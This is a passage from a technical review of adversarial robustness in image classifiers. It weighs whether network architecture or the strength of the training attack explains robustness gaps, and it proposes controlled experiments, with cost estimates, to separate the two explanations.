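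If some designs are more robust because they generalize better from limited data, extra data should reduce their lead. The evidence is mixed. Without extra images, the smallest RobustResNet was 2.8 points ahead of a wide ResNet that uses equal computation. With 500,000 extra images, it reached 63.70%, 0.9 points above the 62.80% that Gowal and colleagues had reported for the wide ResNet. But the 63.70% and 62.80% come from different training methods. When Gowal and colleagues compared networks of different sizes using the same method, the largest network's lead over the smallest grew slightly with extra data.

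Singh and colleagues found another large effect while using the same two-step attack in training. Starting from clean pre-trained weights instead of random ones raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points for ConvNeXt-T and 9.9 points for ViT-S with a convolutional stem. Better starting weights may help a network learn features that generalize, but they also change its loss surface and could make the attack more effective. The light recipe is ambiguous in the same way.

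Nobody has reported the robust generalization gap for XCiT-S12, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 under the same strong attack. If the three models were equally robust on their training images but not on new ones, that would be good evidence for the architecture explanation.

### Size and data on the leaderboards

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks published models by robust accuracy, with AutoAttack as its standard test. Its top models owe their rank to size and training data as well as architecture. In December 2022, the smallest RobustResNet ranked seventh on CIFAR-10 among models tested against perturbations of up to 8/255. The six models above it were all wide ResNets with 70 or 106 layers and roughly 250 million more parameters.

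Extra data mattered even more than size at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking. Gowal and colleagues' largest model, a wide ResNet with 70 layers and 267 million parameters, reached 57.20% robust accuracy without extra photographs and 65.88% with them. Later work replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images from diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise. A better design still helped models trained on such images, but by much less than the extra photographs had. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues redesigned a 70-layer wide ResNet and raised its robust accuracy from 65.02% to 66.33%.

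On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues compared the leading models of 2023 at 4/255:

| Model | Parameters | Attack steps | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 28.6M | 3 | 50.16% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 87.1M | 2 | 54.66% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6M | 3 | 55.82% |
| Swin-B | 87.7M | 3 | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 88.8M | 3 | 56.28% |

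Tripling the size of ConvNeXt added 6.1 points. The four large models are within 1.6 points of each other, although two are convolutional networks and two are vision transformers. With long training and a good recipe, the choice between these designs matters less than model size. Design can still matter at this size, since another group's Swin-B was five points more robust than its ViT-B in an older comparison with three attack steps and 90 epochs.

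All the large models in the table used only images from ImageNet's 1,000-class set for adversarial training. Singh and colleagues also tried starting from weights pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, but this gave no further benefit.

### Training without adversarial examples

Some methods make networks robust without training on adversarial examples at all. Any robustness they produce cannot come from a strong training attack. The simplest adds a penalty on the input gradient to the loss on clean images:

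$$L(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

If λ equals ε, this is the linear prediction of the worst-case loss, so minimizing it is like training against an attack that would be perfect if the loss were linear. The penalty makes the loss less steep at the image, but it does not directly limit how much the loss curves farther away.

This weakness appears in ReLU networks. In the earlier example with a single pixel and a ReLU unit, the linear prediction of the worst-case loss is 0.1, but the true maximum is 0.8. The penalty does not capture this gap because the unit is off at the clean image. With a smooth activation function, the gradient would reflect part of the gap.

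Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that the success of gradient penalties, which researchers had long considered much weaker than adversarial training, depends heavily on smooth activation functions. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with smooth activations reached about 52% robust accuracy using a gradient penalty and no adversarial examples, compared with about 56% for the best three-step adversarial training. The penalty took about 60% as much computation.

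Other methods penalize curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) compared the gradient at a clean image with the gradient a short distance away and penalized the difference. Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searched for the perturbation at which the linear prediction was most wrong and penalized the error there. The second method still takes gradient steps on the image, but to find curvature rather than the highest loss.

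Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with Softplus and a direct penalty on curvature. It reached 47.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, which Xie and colleagues cite as the best result before their own. With one-step adversarial training, Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 reached 46.0% with SiLU and 39.4% with ReLU. The curvature penalty did about as well as one-step adversarial training with a smooth activation function, although the comparison is rough because the models were trained and tested differently.

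These results weaken the claim that robustness requires hard training examples. They are weaker evidence against the claim that such examples explain differences between adversarially trained models, because a strong attack can help even where another method would also work. The penalties also promote a flatter or more linear loss surface, so their success is consistent with local linearity causing both robustness and effective one-step attacks in XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T.

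## Experiments that would separate the two explanations

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the strength of the training attack on ResNet-50, XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T while keeping the rest of the training the same. They could vary the number of attack steps, make the attacks on two designs equally effective, or alter only the gradients that the attacker follows. Nobody appears to have run any of these experiments on these three networks, although two studies ran similar ones on other networks.

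### Varying the number of steps on every design

The most direct experiment would be to train all three designs against PGD with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps, using one recipe, and test the twelve models with AutoAttack. If XCiT-S12 leads ResNet-50 because a single-step attack works better on it during training, extra steps should help ResNet-50 more, and the gap should shrink. If XCiT-S12 learns better from adversarial examples of any strength, the gap should stay about the same.

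The robust accuracies in this table are invented to show the two patterns:

| Attack steps | XCiT-S12 | ResNet-50 if attack strength is the main cause | ResNet-50 if architecture is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 38% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 43% | 40.5% | 37% |
| 10 | 43% | 41% | 37% |

If attack strength is the main cause, the ResNet gains five points from the extra steps and XCiT gains one, so the gap falls from six points to two. Four of the six points would then depend on attack strength, and the other two might too, because even a ten-step attack could fall further short of the worst case on the ResNet than on XCiT. To check this, researchers would need to measure *d*₁₀, the relative shortfall of the ten-step attack, on both designs. If the two values still differed a lot, the extra steps would not have made the attacks equally effective.

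The change in the gap depends on four accuracies, each with its own sampling error. With 5,000 test images, the standard error of one accuracy is about 0.7 points, and that of the change could be as large as 1.4. It would be smaller in practice because all the models are tested on the same images, so some of the errors cancel out. The test could therefore detect a four-point fall in the gap, but not a one-point fall. With all 50,000 validation images, the standard error of the change would be at most 0.4 points.

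A shared recipe may be hard to find, because the light recipe uses the AdamW optimizer, and Bai and colleagues saw ResNet-50 collapse when trained with it. If each design kept its own recipe, the recipes would affect the change in the gap only if their benefits varied with the number of attack steps. The light recipe's benefit seems to vary in this way, because the recipe appears to make few-step attacks more effective.

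### Making the attacks equally effective

Researchers could also adjust the ResNet's attack until it is as effective as XCiT's. They would train XCiT-S12 with a one-step attack and record its *d*₁ after every epoch. After each epoch of the ResNet's training, they would run a long reference attack and several short ones on a fixed sample of images, then pick the number of steps that came closest to XCiT's *d*₁ for that epoch.

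Suppose XCiT's *d*₁ is −0.05 at epoch 40, and the ResNet's is −0.08 with two steps and −0.04 with three. Using two steps on a quarter of the batches and three on the rest gives the ResNet the same average of −0.05. A ResNet trained this way should catch up with XCiT if attack strength explains the gap, but should still be about six points behind if architecture explains it.

Attacks can be equally strong on average but differ in strength on individual images. Durgule found that the average loss rose in much the same way during PGD attacks on two adversarially trained networks of different robustness. The networks differed much more clearly in the step at which each image first fooled them. The more robust network withstood all 20 steps on many images, while the other network's failures were spread over the whole attack. Researchers should therefore match the spread of the shortfalls across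 images as well as their average.

The same comparison can work in the other direction, by weakening the attack on XCiT-S12 until its *d*₁ matches the ResNet's. Flipping the sign of the perturbation on a random fraction *q* of the pixel values would do this better than shortening the step. It keeps the perturbation the same size and, if the loss is nearly linear within the budget, multiplies the attack's gain in loss by about 1 − 2*q*. A shorter step would make the perturbations smaller, so XCiT would in effect train for a smaller budget.

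For example, if the loss is 1.2 on clean images, 1.9 after one step and 2.0 after the reference attack, *d*₁ is −0.05. Reversing 10% of the changes would reduce the increase in loss from 0.7 to 0.56, giving a one-step loss of 1.76 and a *d*₁ of −0.12. When XCiT trains on these weaker examples, it should lose most of its lead if the attack-strength explanation is right and keep it if the architecture explanation is right.

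The experiment would be less conclusive if XCiT kept its lead than if it didn't. Random reversals differ from epoch to epoch, so over time the model is still trained on changes in every harmful direction. A one-step attack's errors on a curved loss surface are more systematic, and a model can learn to exploit them, as it does in catastrophic overfitting.

### Changing only the attacker's gradients

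The closest precedent is Xie and colleagues' experiment on ResNet-50, which smoothed ReLU's slope for the attacker, the learner or both. XCiT and ConvNeXt already use GELU, which is smooth, so researchers could instead make the attacker's gradients worse by using ReLU's slope in its backward pass, while keeping GELU for the learner and every forward pass. In models with ordinary attention, they could compute only the attacker's gradients through rescaled attention scores.

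If attack strength is the main cause, robust accuracy should follow *d*₁ in every design, rising where the attacker's gradients improve and falling where they get worse. If architecture is the main cause, robust accuracy should hardly change. Researchers would have to check that the new gradients changed *d*₁, because otherwise unchanged robust accuracy would not help decide between the explanations. The new gradients may well leave *d*₁ almost unchanged, since the smoothed slope barely strengthened the one-step attack on Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50.

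### Why statistical adjustment is not enough

One could instead measure *d*₁ on existing models and calculate how much architecture matters among those with the same *d*₁. This would take much less compute, but it could give the wrong answer even with perfect measurements.

One reason is that robustness can itself affect *d*₁. Suppose that architecture is the only cause of robustness, and that one-step attacks work better on a model simply because it is robust. In an invented example, let *R* be robust accuracy in percent and let

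$$d_1 = -\frac{60 - R}{200}$$

A ResNet with a robust accuracy of 36% then has a *d*₁ of −0.12, and an XCiT with 42% has a *d*₁ of −0.09. Any two models with the same *d*₁ are equally robust, so adjusting for *d*₁ would show no effect of architecture, even though architecture is the only thing that affects robustness in this example.

Local linearity causes a similar problem, because it may affect both robustness and attack effectiveness. Adjusting for it as well would not solve this, since training against a stronger attack can make the loss more locally linear. The adjustment would then remove part of the effect researchers wanted to measure.

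The choice of models can even reverse the correlation, so that a straighter loss goes with less robustness. *SORA* reports that the gradients before and after a one-step attack pointed in nearly the same direction in a small vision transformer (PertAlign close to 1), while PertAlign could drop to about 0.7 in ResNets. Yet the transformer, trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 with two attack steps, reached only 22.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 20 points below the ResNets. Vision transformers need a lot of data, and CIFAR-10 is small.

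When researchers set the strength of the attack themselves, the model's robustness cannot have determined it. All four experiments have this advantage.

### Studies that combine several designs with several attacks

The largest published comparison of this kind is in the appendix of *SORA*, although its purpose was to compare methods of fast adversarial training. It covers four relatives of ResNet trained with PGD-2 and PGD-10 at 8/255. PreActResNet-18 applies normalization and activation before each convolution instead of after it, and SENet-18 adds squeeze-and-excitation blocks. TissueMNIST, like PathMNIST, consists of small medical images. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs:

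| Dataset | Attack steps | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet-28 | SENet-18 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.30% | 42.24% | 42.69% | 42.72% | 0.48 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.15% | 46.46% | 47.17% | 46.42% | 1.02 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 20.72% | 20.65% | 22.29% | 20.55% | 1.74 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.88% | 22.93% | 25.20% | 22.40% | 2.80 points |
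| PathMNIST | 2 | 40.84% | 42.36% | 38.68% | 43.50% | 4.82 points |
| PathMNIST | 10 | 50.70% | 48.41% | 49.47% | 46.98% | 3.72 points |
| TissueMNIST | 2 | 46.75% | 47.15% | – | 47.43% | 0.68 points |
| TissueMNIST | 10 | 48.56% | 48.66% | – | 48.76% | 0.20 points |

On CIFAR-100, the wide ResNet's lead over PreActResNet-18 grew from 1.6 to 2.3 points as the number of attack steps increased. A weak attack therefore cannot explain the lead, and may have hidden part of it. This fits the architecture explanation, since the wide ResNet has far more capacity. The gaps on CIFAR-10 also grew, but by little more than the variation between runs.

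On PathMNIST, SENet-18 was the most robust design when the training attack used two steps and the least robust when it used ten, while the wide ResNet moved from last place to second. The extra steps added 10.8 points to the wide ResNet but only 3.5 to SENet-18. The two-step ranking therefore reflects how well each design handles a weak training attack more than how robust it can become. On TissueMNIST, the order stayed the same and the small gaps narrowed, as the attack-strength explanation predicts.

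The two-step attack may have been unusually weak. On CIFAR-10, noise-augmented FGSM, which takes only one step, gave PreActResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 43.95%, compared with 42.30% for PGD-2. This may be because noise-augmented FGSM's perturbations can exceed the budget, or because PGD-2 took short steps. *SORA* also did not measure *d*ₖ, so its tables cannot show whether ten steps made the attacks equally effective on all four designs.

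*Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) made a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it changed the attack's update rule as well as the number of steps. Its alternative to PGD, called RGD, follows the raw gradient instead of its sign. It also keeps a hidden copy of the perturbation that may go beyond the budget, and clips only the version it applies to the image. The study trained three small networks of six blocks each and tested them with PGD-10:

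| Training attack | Plain convolutional network | ResNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | 26.00% | 29.32% | 37.86% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 41.35% | 38.15% | 48.33% |
| RGD, 5 steps | 42.76% | 44.67% | 52.15% |
| RGD, 10 steps | 43.03% | 47.16% | 52.19% |

The wide ResNet led under all four training attacks, although its lead over the next-best network fell from 8.5 points with five steps of PGD to 5.0 with ten steps of RGD. The other two networks changed order twice, so ranking them by one training attack would have been misleading. The other ResNet was 3.3 points ahead of the plain network with five steps of PGD, 3.2 points behind with ten, and ahead again with RGD.

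The results for PGD training are surprisingly low. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 18-layer ResNet, trained with only two steps, reached 48% on a stronger test. The networks' small size may be one reason, and badly chosen steps could be another. Against a finished model, seven steps of RGD lowered accuracy only 0.3 points more than seven steps of PGD, so it is hard to attribute the 15-point advantage of training with five-step RGD to attack strength alone. Gradient masking could also have inflated some scores, because the only test was PGD-10.

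Neither study included a modern design trained on ImageNet, and published ImageNet models cannot supply the missing comparison. In the list that Singh and colleagues compiled, ViT-S reached 37.88% with one attack step, 44.04% with two and 39.24% with three. But the three models came from different groups, and the two-step model was pre-trained on clean images and then trained for 300 epochs. These differences outweigh any effect of the attack steps.

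### Controls

All the models in such an experiment would need the same training images, augmentation and number of epochs. If they were given equal computation instead, the multi-step models would train for fewer epochs. Singh and colleagues calculate that 50 epochs with two attack steps take as much computation as 75 with one step or 37.5 with three.

The best step size depends on the design, so researchers would have to tune it separately for each combination of design and number of steps. Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (*Blacksmith*, 2023) found that for a 12-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10, two steps of half the budget worked better than two steps of the full budget (43.51% compared with 42.47%). Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the reverse for an 18-layer ResNet, so using the same step size for both designs would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

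Every combination also needs several runs and a check for catastrophic overfitting. In *SORA*'s one-step training with a random start on CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 averaged 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, SENet-18 27.49%, ResNet-18 14.15% and the wide ResNet 0.00%. The averages and their spread show that SENet-18 collapsed in one of its three runs, ResNet-18 in two and the wide ResNet in all three. Someone who trained each network once could have mistaken a collapse for a 40-point difference between designs. Vision transformers need the same check. A compact one avoided collapse even at 16/255 in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022), but the larger one that Salmani and colleagues trained often collapsed.

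The reference attack must not depend on gradients that a model can mask. PGD-200 alone may be too weak against XCiT. A safer reference would combine PGD-200 with AutoAttack's versions of PGD, attacks that rescale the attention scores and a gradient-free attack, and keep the highest loss for each image. Researchers should choose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy under a multi-step attack on separate images, because choosing by FGSM accuracy favours models against which FGSM has become weak.

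The experiments should use AutoAttack for the final score. Singh and colleagues sometimes replaced it with one of its component attacks to save time, which put their results off by one to two points. That is accurate enough for choosing a training recipe, but not for detecting whether a gap has shrunk by a point or two.

### Cost and a cheaper pilot

Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 with one attack step in 19.5 hours on 64 cores of Google's TPUv4 chips. If time follows the number of forward and backward passes, ten steps would take 5.5 times as long:

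| Attack steps | Passes per update | Estimated training time for XCiT-S12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19.5 hours |
| 2 | 3 | 29 hours |
| 5 | 6 | 59 hours |
| 10 | 11 | 107 hours |

The real times would probably be shorter, because an attack step takes less computation than a weight update. Salmani and colleagues measured 14,315 seconds for FGSM training and 63,649 seconds for PGD-10, which is 4.4 times as long. At that ratio, ten-step training of XCiT-S12 would take about 87 hours. An older rule of thumb in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) multiplies the clean training time by the number of attack steps. Clean training would take about 9.75 hours based on the number of passes, so the rule gives about 98 hours for ten steps. This is less than the 107 hours estimated from the number of passes because the rule leaves out the weight update.

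Training the three designs with each of the four step counts, three times each, would take about 1,930 hours (80 days) on the same hardware if the other two designs train as fast as XCiT. Using Salmani and colleagues' timings, it would take about 70 days. Comparing only XCiT-S12 and ResNet-50 with one and ten steps would take 32 days, estimated from the number of passes. Starting from clean pre-trained weights and training for 50 epochs, as Singh and colleagues did, would cut that time by more than half. But XCiT's lead over the ResNet arose in training from random weights, and pre-training might change how effective the attacks are.

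Measuring *d*ₖ with a 200-step reference attack on 50,000 images requires 10 million passes, about as many as four epochs of one-step training on ImageNet. Researchers would have to use a smaller sample to match the attacks after every epoch. With 2,000 images, the reference attack would add only about 15% to the compute for a one-step epoch.

A pilot on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, would need about a tenth of the computation, so all 36 training runs would take around eight days. It would show whether the ResNet's *d*ₖ approaches XCiT's as the number of steps grows, and whether the gap in robustness shrinks at the same time. A budget of 4/255 would be safer, since plain FGSM training collapsed on ImageNet-100 at 8/255 in *SORA*.

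The pilot could not establish the size of the effect on the full dataset, because gaps between designs can change completely with the amount of data. While developing their recipe, Debenedetti and colleagues found XCiT-S12 21 points more robust than DeiT-S on a 100-class subset, but four points less robust on the full ImageNet with the usual transformer recipe. The tests differed (APGD-CE on the subset and AutoAttack on the full dataset), but that cannot explain such a large reversal. With fewer images, poor generalization probably limits robustness more and attack strength limits it less, so a pilot could also underestimate the role of the attack.

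### Reading mixed results

The experiments may well disagree. Strengthening the ResNet's attack tests whether a stronger attack is enough for the ResNet to catch up, while weakening XCiT's attack tests whether XCiT needs a strong one to stay ahead. The answers can combine in four ways:

| ResNet-50 catches up with a stronger attack | XCiT-S12 loses its lead with a weaker attack | Most likely reading |
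|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Attack strength explains most of the gap |
| No | No | Architecture explains most of the gap |
| No | Yes | XCiT needs a strong attack, but it also learns more from one than the ResNet does |
| Yes | No | A stronger attack can make up for the ResNet's weakness, but XCiT's lead has another source |

In the last case, researchers should first suspect the way they weakened the attack, because random reversals may do less harm than the systematic errors of a one-step attack.

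If the gap shrinks only partly, the share due to each cause can vary with the perturbation budget. For example, the gap might fall from 6 points to 2 at a budget of 4/255, but from 8 to 5 at a larger one. The shares can also depend on the order of the changes, as they did when Xie and colleagues improved the gradients for the attacker and the learner separately. They could differ between ConvNeXt-T and XCiT-S12, and averaging the two models' results would hide this.

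Even a ResNet that caught up completely would not rule out a role for architecture, because the design may be why a one-step attack is strong. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* reports that moving the filters of a convolutional network's first layer two or three pixels at a time instead of one made catastrophic overfitting less severe, as did replacing the activation function. In such a case, the architecture causes the robustness by making the attack stronger. An engineer could then get much the same benefit by changing the design or by using more attack steps.
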